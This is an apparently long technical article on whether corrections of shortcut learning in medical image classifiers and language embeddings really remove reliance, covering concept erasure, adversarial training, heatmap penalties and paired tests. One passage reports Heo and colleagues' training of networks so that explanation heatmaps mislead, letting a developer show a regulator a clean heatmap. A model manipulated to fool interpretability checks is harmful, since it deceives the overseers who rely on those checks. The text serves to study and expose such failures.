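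After a projection, developers may fine-tune the later layers to adapt them to the changed activations, but they have to keep the earlier layers frozen. Otherwise the network can learn to represent the ruler along a new direction that the projection doesn't remove, which brings back the shortcut.

Average accuracy can rise even when a correction makes the model less accurate on its worst group. On Camelyon17, projection with SpRAy's labels raised mean group accuracy from 75.4% to 76.5% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 32.2%. With the true labels, the same method raised worst-group accuracy to 65.3%, so errors in SpRAy's labels caused the loss.

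The experiments by Pahde and colleagues suggest that a better direction reduces the loss of accuracy on clean images but doesn't always prevent it. Correcting VGG16 for brightness with the SVM filter lowered accuracy on clean radiographs from 0.78 to 0.69, while using the pattern left it at 0.78. But correcting ResNet18 for the timestamp with the pattern lowered accuracy on clean skin images by 8 points, more than any of the filters did.

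Their correction of EfficientNet-B0 for adhesive bandages, a real artifact in ISIC 2019, reduced accuracy with no visible benefit. With the pattern, the share of the heatmap on the bandage fell from 0.37 to 0.34, and ΔTCAV fell from 0.20 to 0.14, so both scores improved. Accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.84 on clean images and from 0.82 to 0.79 on images with a bandage. The correction was meant to close the 5-point gap between the two, but the gap didn't change.

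## Why a low score after correction can hide continued reliance

After a correction, developers commonly rerun their detector and cite the lower score as proof. If they projected out the detector's own direction, the old detector would fail whether or not the model still relied on the feature. A new probe or heatmap is a better check, but its score can also fall when the correction hasn't worked. The feature may survive in a form the detector can't pick up, or training may have changed the score more than the model's decisions. The model may also have switched to another shortcut, or may return to the old one after further training.

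### Features that survive the correction

An early example comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Researchers measured a word's gender bias by its projection on the direction from "she" to "he". One correction set this projection to zero for every word except those that refer to gender by definition, such as "mother". Another trained new embeddings that gathered the gender information in a single coordinate, which developers could then drop.

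Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested both corrections by taking the words with the strongest original bias and checking whether the corrected embeddings still separated "male" words from "female" ones. The table gives the percentage accuracy before and after correction.

| Test | Projection set to zero | Gender coordinate dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters | 99.9 → 92.5 | 100 → 85.6 |
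| Predicting the bias of 4,000 new words | 98.3 → 88.9 | 98.7 → 96.5 |

The clustering algorithm received no gender labels. The prediction came from a support vector machine with a curved boundary, which the researchers trained on 1,000 other words.

The corrections changed each word's relation to "he" and "she" but hardly changed its relation to other words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Measuring only along the direction that the correction had removed missed this remaining bias. A simple clustering algorithm found it by assigning each point to the nearer of two cluster centres. This divides the space with a flat boundary, so a new linear probe would probably have found the bias too.

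Gonen and Goldberg measured what the embeddings encode, not the decisions of a model that uses them. Later methods remove more of the encoded information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes one that reduces the accuracy of probes for gender in GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, to nearly random. Gender became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions.

Adversarial training fails this check in a different way, because the detector is part of the training. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while a second classifier, the adversary, tried to predict the author's race from the network's activations. They inferred race from dialect and location. Half of the tweets came from each group, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The adversary's accuracy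 soon fell to about that level and stayed there, and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data.

The researchers then froze the network and trained a new probe on its activations. The probe had the same design as the adversary and used the same data, yet it reached 56.0% accuracy. Accuracy was 59.7% on activations from 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. Three other combinations of task and attribute gave similar results.

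| Main task | Attribute | New probe without adversarial training | New probe after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary scored about 50% in all four cases. For gender and age, the training had removed very little, although the adversary's score would suggest complete success. This is probably because the adversary learns from a network that is continually updated to defeat it, while a new probe learns from fixed activations.

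Stronger adversaries didn't reliably solve the problem. Using five at once lowered the new probe's accuracy on race in the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%. When sentiment and race were correlated in the data, which is closer to the situation that produces a shortcut, a new probe reached 60.6% on a model trained with the standard adversary and between 63.8% and 69.4% on models trained with larger ones. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that the adversary's score "cannot be trusted" and that developers should check it with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data.

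### A guarantee against linear probes

Some methods come with a proof that no new linear probe can succeed. The best known is least-squares concept erasure, which *LEACE* (2023) introduced. A linear probe computes a score b + w·a from the activations a, so its average score for a group of photographs depends only on the group's average activations:

average score = b + w · (average activations).

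If photographs with and without rulers have the same average activations, every linear probe gives both groups the same average score. The usual training losses are convex, so the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. No linear probe can therefore achieve a lower loss than one that gives every photograph the same score. Conversely, if no linear probe can do better than that, the average activations must be equal.

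LEACE makes the groups' average activations equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. It rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, projects out the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no feature such as the presence of a ruler, this removes a single direction, which avoids much of the damage from repeated projection. To remove grammatical categories from a language model, LEACE took out 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of iterative null-space projection took out 360, and a probe could still predict the categories better than chance.

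But the guarantee covers only linear probes. Consider four photographs and two activations, in an arrangement known as the XOR problem.

| Photograph | a₁ | a₂ | a₁ + a₂ | a₁ × a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a ruler | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| With a ruler | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Without a ruler | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Without a ruler | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The average activation is (0, 0) with and without a ruler, so LEACE changes nothing, and a linear probe trained in the usual way returns the same score for all four photographs. (A straight line could still put three of the four on the correct side, but its training loss would be higher.) The product a₁ × a₂ identifies every ruler, and a network can do the same without multiplying. One unit can output a₁ + a₂ when the sum is positive, and another can output −(a₁ + a₂) when that is positive. Their sum is 2 for every photograph with a ruler and 0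 for every photograph without one. If these activations come from a middle layer, later layers can add that result to the melanoma score.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, applied LEACE to the activations of four vision networks for 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a set of face photographs, and measured how much nonlinear information remained. A linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the proof requires. On new photographs, linear probes averaged between 0.54 and 0.55, depending on the network, and small neural networks averaged between 0.86 and 0.90. A developer who reported only the linear probe would have missed almost all the remaining information.

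### A perfect probe score can require reliance

When the feature and the diagnosis are correlated, LEACE has a stranger effect. Return to the dataset in which melanomas make up 89% of the photographs with rulers and 18% of those without. Let a linear model score melanomas d points higher than moles on average, with or without a ruler, and let the average mole score m₁ with a ruler and m₀ without. The average scores are then

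with a ruler: m₁ + 0.89d

without a ruler: m₀ + 0.18d.

LEACE makes these two averages equal, so m₁ − m₀ = −0.71d. A lesion with a ruler now scores lower than one with the same diagnosis but no ruler, by 71% of the score difference between a melanoma and a mole. If the lesions are otherwise alike, the ruler causes that drop. He et al. prove more generally that when the feature and diagnosis are correlated, no linear score can simultaneously satisfy LEACE's condition, distinguish the diagnoses, and have the same average with and without the feature within each diagnosis.

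They observed this in chest radiographs. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest tube, and classifiers are known to use the tube as a shortcut for the diagnosis. In 19,237 radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand, 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The team took activations from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs, used LEACE to remove the tube feature from them, and trained a linear classifier for pneumothorax on the edited activations. They also tried TC-LEACE, a variant that removes the tube's average effect separately within each diagnosis. The table gives AUCs. Its first two rows compare images of pneumothorax with images that show neither a pneumothorax nor a tube.

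| Measure | Uncorrected | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumothorax without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Detecting pneumothorax with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, all images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting the tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting the tube within a diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

A tube made a pneumothorax easier to detect before the correction and much harder to detect after LEACE. Patients with and without tubes differ in other ways, so the gap in any one column may not reflect reliance alone. But the images are the same in every column, so the correction must have caused the reversal.

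The tube-detection scores over all images would have led a developer to choose the wrong correction method. The best detector scored 0.804 after LEACE and 0.857 after TC-LEACE, which makes LEACE appear more thorough. TC-LEACE's higher score is mostly because a detector that can recognize a pneumothorax can guess that there is a tube. Among images with the same diagnosis, where such guesses don't help, the two methods scored about the same. TC-LEACE also kept far more of the linear classifier's accuracy.

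He and colleagues were studying privacy, so they asked what an outsider could recover from shared activations. The harm to diagnosis also depended on the type of classifier, since a small neural network trained on the same LEACE activations lost only 0.021 in AUC. Only 170 of the radiographs showed a tube without a pneumothorax, so the comparisons within the healthy group are the least certain.

### When the score is the training target

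Developers who penalise a heatmap or gradient during training often report results on the same measure afterwards. Training optimises that measure directly, so the score can improve even if the model's decisions still depend on the spurious feature.

For example, let r be the visibility of a ruler, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully visible, and compare two models whose melanoma probability p depends on nothing else:

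model A: p = r

model B: p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−20(r − 0.5))).

Model A has a gradient of 1 everywhere. Model B rises steeply in the middle but is almost flat near r = 0 (no ruler) and r = 1 (a clear ruler), where its gradient is about 0.0009. If every training photograph has either a clear ruler or none, the penalty applies only at those two values. Changing model A into model B reduces the gradient there by a factor of about 1,000, but adding a ruler still raises the probability by more than 0.999.

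Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered heatmaps in large networks deliberately. They took three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained them further to minimise

classification loss + λ × distance between the heatmap and a chosen target,

where λ sets the weight of the second part. In one experiment, the target was a heatmap that highlighted only the edges of the picture. In another, the target for pictures containing an elephant and a fire engine was to swap the two heatmaps, so that the explanation for "elephant" highlighted the fire engine.

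The networks' accuracy fell by only about 2%, or about 1% when the correct class only had to be among the top five answers. The heatmaps highlighted the edges across the validation set as well as on the training pictures, even when the object was in the centre. A network that classified objects by the edges of the picture couldn't have stayed so accurate, so the heatmaps no longer showed what the decisions depended on. Training a network to change one method's heatmaps also changed those from other methods, so checking with a second method is a weak safeguard.

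Heo and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict income from census data. Its heatmap gave race and sex high importance. After further training to reduce the importance of both to zero, the heatmap gave them little importance, and accuracy was essentially the same. The researchers imagine a developer submitting such a model to a regulator who sees only the new heatmap. The model may still have used race and sex, but equal accuracy doesn't prove it, since other entries might have replaced them. Changing only race and sex for the same person would show whether the model's prediction still depends on them.

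A developer who in good faith penalises relevance on a ruler minimises a formula of the same form, with a target of zero relevance on the ruler's pixels. The formula doesn't specify whether the decision has to change or only the heatmap. The bandage correction by Pahde and colleagues had a similar result without intent to deceive. The heatmap share and ΔTCAV both improved, but the accuracy gap stayed the same.

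*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) concludes from theory and experiments that widely used explanation methods should not be used as proof that a model's decisions are fair and sensible. It proposes keeping only the part of a heatmap that reflects how real images vary, because this part is harder to manipulate. Estimating that variation for a collection as large as ImageNet takes a lot of computation. Both studies involved deliberate manipulation, so they show that a heatmap can change this much while accuracy holds, but not how often this happens in honest corrections.

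### Another shortcut takes over

A correction can end a model's reliance on one feature and increase its reliance on another. A detector for the original feature then correctly gives a low score, but it doesn't measure the model's reliance on the other feature.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dataset with two shortcuts to study this. Each picture shows a car on a background, with another object beside it. The model has to distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, the background matched the type of car in 95% of pictures. The object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, also matched in 95%, independently of the background.

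The researchers corrected the model by discarding training pictures until the chosen shortcut no longer correlated with the type of car. The table gives the resulting accuracy in per cent, calculated from the gaps they report. "Usual mix" means pictures in the same proportions as the training data.

| Training data | Usual mix | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
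| Uncorrected | 97.8 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 29.3 |
| Balanced for background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Balanced for object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Balanced for both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

Balancing the backgrounds made the model slightly more accurate with a misleading background than on the usual mix, but its accuracy with a misleading object fell by 30 percentage points. A developer who tested only backgrounds would miss this drop and report complete success. Balancing the objects did even more harm, lowering accuracy with a misleading background by about 50 points.

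After the backgrounds were balanced, the object still matched the type of car in 95% of the remaining pictures, so the model could still gain accuracy by using it. Balancing also left only about a tenth of the training pictures, so the model had fewer examples from which to learn what the cars look like. Other corrections also increased the object's accuracy gap, by different amounts. Last-layer retraining for the background increased that gap only from 11.3 to 13.6 points, but it also reduced the background's gap by only about 5 points.

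The model doesn't always switch to another shortcut when developers know about every shortcut. With labels for both background and object, a method that trains separate outputs for each combination of the two reached 89.0% on the usual mix and lost no more than 2.2 points in any of the other three columns. But developers rarely have a complete list of shortcuts.

Li and colleagues found a real example in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation pictures lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The researchers then retrained the last layer of such a network on pictures with altered textures, a common way to make models rely less on texture. Reliance on texture fell, but the watermark's boost to accuracy on cartons rose from 30 to 36 points. This is weaker evidence than the car experiment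 because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so the 6-point rise amounts to three pictures.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a theoretical explanation for a simple linear model. When developers make the model ignore more of its shortcuts, worst-group accuracy never falls, but accuracy in individual groups can. Deep networks trained on artificial and real images showed the same pattern. The car experiment also fits this pattern. Balancing the backgrounds raised the lowest accuracy in the table from 29.3% to 56.2%, but the model did much worse with misleading objects. A rise in worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't rule out a new problem in a group where the model used to do well.

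### Reliance that returns with further training

A detection score describes the model at the time of the test. If developers train any part of the model afterwards, reliance can return even when the activations they tested don't change.

"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" reports this in a model that predicts people's professions from short biographies. After LEACE removed gender from the last hidden layer of BERT, a language model, linear probes could predict gender no better than by guessing. The paper's bias measure compares how often the classifier correctly identified the profession of women and men who had the same job, and combines the differences across all professions into one figure.

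| Profession classifier | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Activations after LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Refitted on activations after LEACE | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Refitting the profession classifier recovered 0.8 percentage points of accuracy but also brought back about two thirds of the bias that had been removed. The activations were the same before and after refitting, so a gender probe would have given the same result both times. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which covers the average over all biographies, while the gap used to measure bias compares women and men within a profession. The gap isn't a direct measure of reliance on gender, since women's and men's biographies may differ in other ways, but its increase came entirely from the refitting.

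Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, found that a pretrained network's biases can persist after developers adapt it to a new task, even when they have explicitly removed the bias from the new data. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that adapted models can inherit biases, but that fairly small changes to the new data could correct them, often with little loss of performance.

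Both studies found that the starting network matters, but they differ mainly on how easily developers can overcome its influence. Both started with biased networks rather than corrected ones, so they are only indirect evidence that a shortcut will return when a corrected network is trained further. The biography experiment is more direct evidence, although it involved refitting only one layer.

### What a new detector can establish

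A developer could reply that these failures call for better detectors, and that finding nothing with a powerful new detector is good evidence that the model has been corrected. The reply has a sound basis, because if a layer's activations contain no information about rulers, nothing the model computes from them alone can contain any.

A simple bound makes this more precise. Take a set of photographs, half of them with rulers, and let A be the accuracy of the best possible ruler detector on a layer's activations. The model's own decision can serve as a crude detector by predicting "ruler" whenever the model reports melanoma. If the model reports melanoma in a share p₁ of the photographs with rulers and p₀ of those without, this detector's accuracy is

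(1 + p₁ − p₀) ÷ 2.

This accuracy can't exceed A, so p₁ − p₀ is at most 2A − 1. Predicting "ruler" whenever the model reports a mole gives the same limit for p₀ − p₁. If the best possible detector is right 52% of the time, the two shares can differ by at most 4 percentage points.

Nobody knows the accuracy of the best possible detector, and any detector that developers train gives only a lower limit for A. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, the adversary's 49% seemed to rule out any difference between the groups, but the new probe's 56% showed that the activations contained enough information for a difference of at least 12 points. A detector is useful evidence only if it is at least as flexible as the layers that follow and developers train it on enough photographs covering the forms that rulers take in practice. They also have to choose a layer that no connection bypasses.

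Even the best possible detector can miss complete reliance on a spurious feature if developers test all diagnoses together. For example, a test set might contain equal numbers of melanomas and moles, with rulers in half the photographs of each, and a model might always be right without a ruler and always wrong with one. The model then reports melanoma for half of the photographs with rulers and half of those without. If its activations encode only this answer, no detector can predict rulers from them better than by guessing, even though adding a ruler reverses every decision. Testing melanomas and moles separately reveals the reliance, because within each diagnosis the model gives one answer with a ruler and the other without. He et al. use the same logic to argue for tests within each diagnosis.

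Recent work on language models has made detectors stronger but hasn't removed the uncertainty. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that nonlinear probes easily recover attributes after linear erasure. With existing nonlinear methods, it remains unclear whether the attribute is gone or just harder to recover. The paper proposes a method with a guarantee, but the guarantee holds only under stated conditions on the whole population of cases. *MANCE* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear methods on data including chatbot responses labelled for safety, and measures how much information remains.

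In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), researchers trained new linear probes after editing the activations of three language models. One edit shrank certain directions without deleting them, so the new probes could scale them up again and were as accurate as before, at 89.3%. LEACE did lower the accuracy of new probes, but the researchers describe the result as "not absence of semantic information". They generated no text from the edited models, so the experiment doesn't show how the edits affected the models' answers.

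Sometimes a linear method does appear to be enough. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports using LEACE to remove grammatical information from models for translation and for converting sentences into logical form. The researchers judged any remaining nonlinear information to be negligible, based partly on the models' performance after the removal rather than on probes alone.

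The more often a detector finds continued reliance when it exists, the more a negative result should reassure an assessor. Suppose an assessor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model still relies on rulers. If the detector finds 80% of such problems and raises false alarms for 5% of corrected models, a negative result lowers that probability to 17%. If it finds only 20% of them, with the same false alarm rate, the probability falls only to 46%. In Cajas and colleagues' test with 1,000 cases, linear probes found every moderate shortcut and none of the small ones. A negative result from those probes would be strong evidence against a moderate shortcut of the kind tested, but would leave the probability of a small one unchanged.

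## Testing whether the model still uses the feature

An assessor can test directly whether a model relies on a feature by changing the feature and comparing the model's outputs. If a ruler in the image still raises the predicted probability of melanoma, the model fails the test, even if no probe can find the ruler in its activations. There are five common test designs, which differ mainly in how they obtain cases with and without the feature.

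| Test | What the tester compares | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test | The same case with and without the artifact | Average effect, flip rate | Editing can change something else |
| Artifact in every class | A clean test set and a copy with the artifact in every image | Accuracy gap | Opposite changes cancel out |
| Worst-group accuracy | Real cases, grouped by diagnosis and artifact | Lowest group accuracy | Groups differ in other ways, or are empty |
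| Reversed correlation | Cases where the artifact fits the diagnosis and cases where it contradicts it | Accuracy gap | Overcorrected models can score well |
| New sites | Performance at old and new hospitals | Fall in performance | The fall can have many causes |

### Paired tests

The tester takes photographs without a ruler, adds a ruler to a copy of each and runs both versions through the model. The tester can also remove rulers from photographs that have one. The two main measures are the average effect, which is the mean absolute change in the output, and the flip rate, which is the share of pairs for which the decision changes.

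The flip rate depends on the decision threshold, so the tester has to use the product's own threshold. The tester should also report flips separately for each diagnosis, because labeling a mole as melanoma can lead to a needless excision, while missing a melanoma can leave it untreated.

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) tested the model both by removing coloured patches from benign images and by pasting patches into malignant ones. As in Le and colleagues' data, only benign lesions had patches beside them (46% did). The researchers removed patches by inpainting, in which software fills an area with plausible skin. To correct the model, they inpainted every patch in the training data and retrained.

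| Edit | Average effect: before correction | Average effect: after | Flip rate: before correction | Flip rate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch removed from benign lesions | about 0.27 | almost 0 | 21.1% | 0.6% |
| Patch added to malignant lesions | about 0.4 | about 0.2 | 69.5% | 33.5% |

The corrected model recognised 84% of the malignant lesions without a patch and 51% with one, so adding a patch could still change the decision for a third of them. A developer who only removed patches would have reported an almost perfect correction.

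Nauta and colleagues suggest that the retrained model reacted to patches because it had never seen any in training. If so, it had not learned that patches mean "benign", but a patch in the clinic would still cause it to miss cancers. Deleting an artifact from the training data therefore does not train a model to ignore it. For that, the developer would need training images with patches beside both benign and malignant lesions.

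The researchers also checked whether the large drops in probability came from the patch or from losing the part of the image it covered. They discarded 131 of the 492 malignant test images because the pasted patch overlapped the lesion. In the rest, they inpainted the area that the patch would have covered, and the large drops disappeared, which showed that the patch had caused them.

In a third check, the researchers inpainted random areas of images without patches. The predictions mostly stayed close to the originals, although the uncorrected model's sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.870. In a few images the inpainting happened to cover ruler marks, and the predicted probability of cancer dropped. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions in this collection, so the model may have been using them as a second shortcut.

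### The artifact in every class

Many studies report only accuracy, first on a clean test set and then on a copy with the artifact in every image. The artifact must appear in images of every diagnosis, because if it appeared only beside melanomas, as in the training data, a model relying on the shortcut would still give the right answer.

Pahde and colleagues used this design in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. They inserted their dark circular frame into 20% of the melanoma images used for training, then trained ResNet50, a common image network, to distinguish eight types of skin lesion. Its accuracy was 0.87 on clean test images and 0.28 when all of them had the circle. The appendix shows that the errors came from the model calling other lesions melanoma, which it did for 2% of them without the circle and 85% with it.

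The gap between two accuracies is a net figure. It equals the share of images that change from right to wrong minus the share that change from wrong to right, so the flip rate can be much higher. If the accuracy is a without the artifact and b with it, the model must be right both times on at least a + b − 1 of the images. When the images are otherwise the same, the flip rate is therefore somewhere between

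|a − b| and 2 − a − b.

In the same study, the best correction of a radiograph model gave accuracies of 0.82 and 0.79. The gap is only 3 percentage points, but the flip rate could be anywhere from 3% to 39%. A developer who has run this test already has the pairs and can count the flips without further testing.

### One correction, several verdicts

The study compared several gradient penalties and projections:

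- RRR ("right for the right reasons") penalises the gradient at pixels that show the artifact.
- RR-ClArC penalises the gradient along the artifact's CAV.
- P-ClArC projects the CAV out of every image's activations.
- Reactive P-ClArC does so only if the image seems to contain the artifact.

The table gives the ResNet50 results for the first three. The radiograph model learned to associate brightness with an enlarged heart after the researchers brightened 10% of the training images that showed one. The table has no heatmap share for this model.

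| Task and correction | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with artifact | Heatmap share on artifact | ΔTCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, uncorrected | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Skin, RRR | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Skin, RR-ClArC | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Skin, P-ClArC | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Radiographs, uncorrected | 0.81 | 0.44 | – | 0.33 |
| Radiographs, RR-ClArC | 0.82 | 0.79 | – | 0.00 |
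| Radiographs, P-ClArC | 0.72 | 0.76 | – | 0.30 |

An assessor who received only one of these measures could reach very different conclusions about the same correction.

| Correction | ΔTCAV alone | Heatmap share alone | Accuracy with artifact alone | Both accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, RR-ClArC | Complete success | Partial success | Large improvement | Large improvement, but a gap of 0.10 remains |
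| Skin, RRR | Slightly worse than before | Almost no effect | Clear improvement | Gap down from 0.59 to 0.33, still large |
| Radiographs, P-ClArC | Almost no effect | No result | Large improvement | Artifact does little harm, but clean accuracy is down by 0.09 |

RR-ClArC's perfect ΔTCAV is unsurprising, because its penalty applies to the same gradient along the CAV that is used to compute TCAV. Some of the remaining gap of 0.10 may come from the circle hiding part of a lesion, rather than from the model relying on the circle. But hidden lesions can't explain most of the original loss of accuracy. The corrected model classified 76% of the images with the circle correctly, so those images must contain enough information to reach that accuracy.

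P-ClArC left the radiograph model slightly more accurate on brightened images than on clean ones. It also left the endoscopy model more accurate on images with an artificial timestamp (0.92) than on images without one (0.83). The reactive version matched P-ClArC's accuracy on images with the artifact and kept accuracy on clean images at its original level in both tasks. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from applying the projection to images without the artifact.

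The damage was worse in another network, VGG16. P-ClArC raised VGG16's accuracy on skin images with the circle from 0.25 to 0.58, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 0.85 to 0.42.

### When the scores and the tests disagree

The disagreement was greatest in a vision transformer. For this model, Pahde and colleagues reported the underlying sensitivity, the gradient multiplied by the CAV, because it shows finer differences than ΔTCAV. RR-ClArC reduced this sensitivity to 0.00 on all three tasks, but the model still failed when the artifact was present.

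| Task | Accuracy, clean, after correction | With artifact, before | With artifact, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, circle | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Endoscopy, timestamp | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Radiographs, brightness | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

Accuracy was the misleading measure for the electrocardiograms with added noise. The affected condition was an enlarged left ventricle. The table shows results when every test recording contained the noise. When none did, accuracy was 0.96 and the false alarm rate for this condition was 0.00, whether or not the model had been corrected.

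| Correction | Accuracy | False alarms | Heatmap share on noise | ΔTCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.94 | 43% | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| RRR | 0.95 | 32% | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.96 | 9% | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| P-ClArC | 0.96 | 2% | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The uncorrected model lost only 2 points of accuracy, probably because accuracy was measured across 23 conditions and the noise mainly affected one. But it wrongly reported an enlarged ventricle in 43% of the recordings without one. ΔTCAV started low and rose as the false alarms fell, so a developer who chose the correction with the lowest ΔTCAV would have chosen the worst one.

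The share of a heatmap that falls on a feature can overstate or understate how much the model relies on it. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) inserted the words "Clever Hans" into some training images of one type of skin lesion. After correction with RRR, the share of VGG16's heatmap on the words fell from 76% to 12%, but accuracy on images with the words rose only from 19% to 32%. Accuracy on the original images was 85%, so the model still relied heavily on the words.

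EfficientNet-B0 showed the opposite pattern. The researchers corrected it with a method that adds the artifact's CAV to the activations of every training image, so the artifact no longer helps predict the label. Accuracy on images with the words rose from 30% to 79%, but the heatmap share also rose slightly, from 64% to 66%.

*Reveal to Revise* also includes a test with real rulers, which the researchers cut out of some photographs and pasted into others. They corrected a VGG16 model for pen marks, bandages and rulers in turn. The share of the heatmap on rulers fell from 24% to 8.5%, but accuracy on the images with pasted rulers rose only from 68.7% to 71.8%, compared with about 80% on the originals. The researchers warn that pasted artifacts may cover useful parts of the image, so some of the remaining gap may not be due to reliance on rulers.

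### Groups of real cases

To measure worst-group accuracy, the tester sorts unedited photographs into four groups by diagnosis (melanoma or mole) and by whether a ruler is present, then reports the model's lowest accuracy among the groups. This shows how the model performs on actual patients, including those for whom the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Nauta and colleagues' results illustrate two problems with this test. None of their malignant images originally had a patch, so the most dangerous group was empty. The other groups also differed in ways other than the patch.

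| Group | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without patch | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| Malignant, without patch | 90.2% | 86.8% |

Before the correction, the model was 46 points more accurate on benign lesions with a patch than on those without. But when the researchers removed the patches, accuracy on the same lesions fell by only 21 points, so more than half of the difference between the groups must have had another cause. The researchers suspect that patches were more common beside lesions that were obviously benign.

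After the correction, removing a patch flipped just 0.6% of decisions, although worst-group accuracy had risen by only 5 points. The accuracy gain understated the change because the benign lesions without patches were still hard to classify for reasons that correcting for patches could not fix.

Testers can reduce this problem by comparing lesions of similar size and difficulty, if they have enough of them. They should also publish each group's accuracy and number of cases, since readers can't tell from the lowest accuracy alone whether a group was empty.

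### Reversing the correlation

Another design tests the model on images that reverse the correlation in the training data, so that rulers appear beside moles but not beside melanomas. Testers can select such images from an archive or create them by editing.

A test set in which the feature points to the wrong class can expose both false positives and missed cases. For example, suppose a model reports melanoma whenever it detects a ruler. On a test set with equal numbers of melanomas and moles, it scores 100% if only the melanomas have rulers, 50% if every lesion has one and 0% if only the moles do. Accuracy below chance is hard to explain unless the model relies on the feature. The accuracy of Li and colleagues' uncorrected car classifier fell well below chance when both the background and the nearby object were misleading.

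But a high score on the reversed set doesn't prove that a correction worked. If the correction goes too far, a ruler can lower the melanoma score, as in the earlier example of least-squares concept erasure. The reversal then makes the model more accurate, just as the original correlation does for the uncorrected model. A model that ignores rulers should be about equally accurate on both sets if the lesions are equally difficult.

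A developer who tunes a correction on the reversed set can also train the model to do well on that particular mixture. The assessor should therefore keep some reversed cases that the developer hasn't seen.

### Data from new sites

Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of. The Spanish radiographs exposed a problem with DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 model, but the researchers needed further tests to find out what it was using.

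A fall in performance at a new hospital can have several causes, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and labelling practices. Cajas and colleagues cite a finding that the scanner model strongly predicts whether a patient has a hip fracture. If a hip fracture classifier does worse at a hospital with different scanners, it may have relied on the scanner model, or the new hospital's patients may be harder to diagnose.

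Stable performance doesn't prove a correction either, because the shortcut may work at the new site too. A clinic that puts a ruler in every photograph would be a good place to test for reliance on rulers. Rulers can't help the model distinguish melanomas from moles there, and a model that treats them as a sign of cancer will raise many false alarms. Editing the rulers out of some of the photographs would then show whether they are the cause.

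### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

None of these tests fully works for attributes such as age or sex, which nobody can edit in isolation. Age is also partly valid evidence, because it affects the risk of many diseases. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) introduces an indirect test for such cases. The test varies how strongly a model encodes the attribute and checks whether the model's fairness changes as a result.

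They first applied it to models that detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest radiographs:

1. They gave the network a second output that predicts age. Multiplying this output's training signal by a positive number made the shared layers encode age more strongly, and a negative number made them encode it less.
2. They trained five models at each of 25 settings, or 125 in all.
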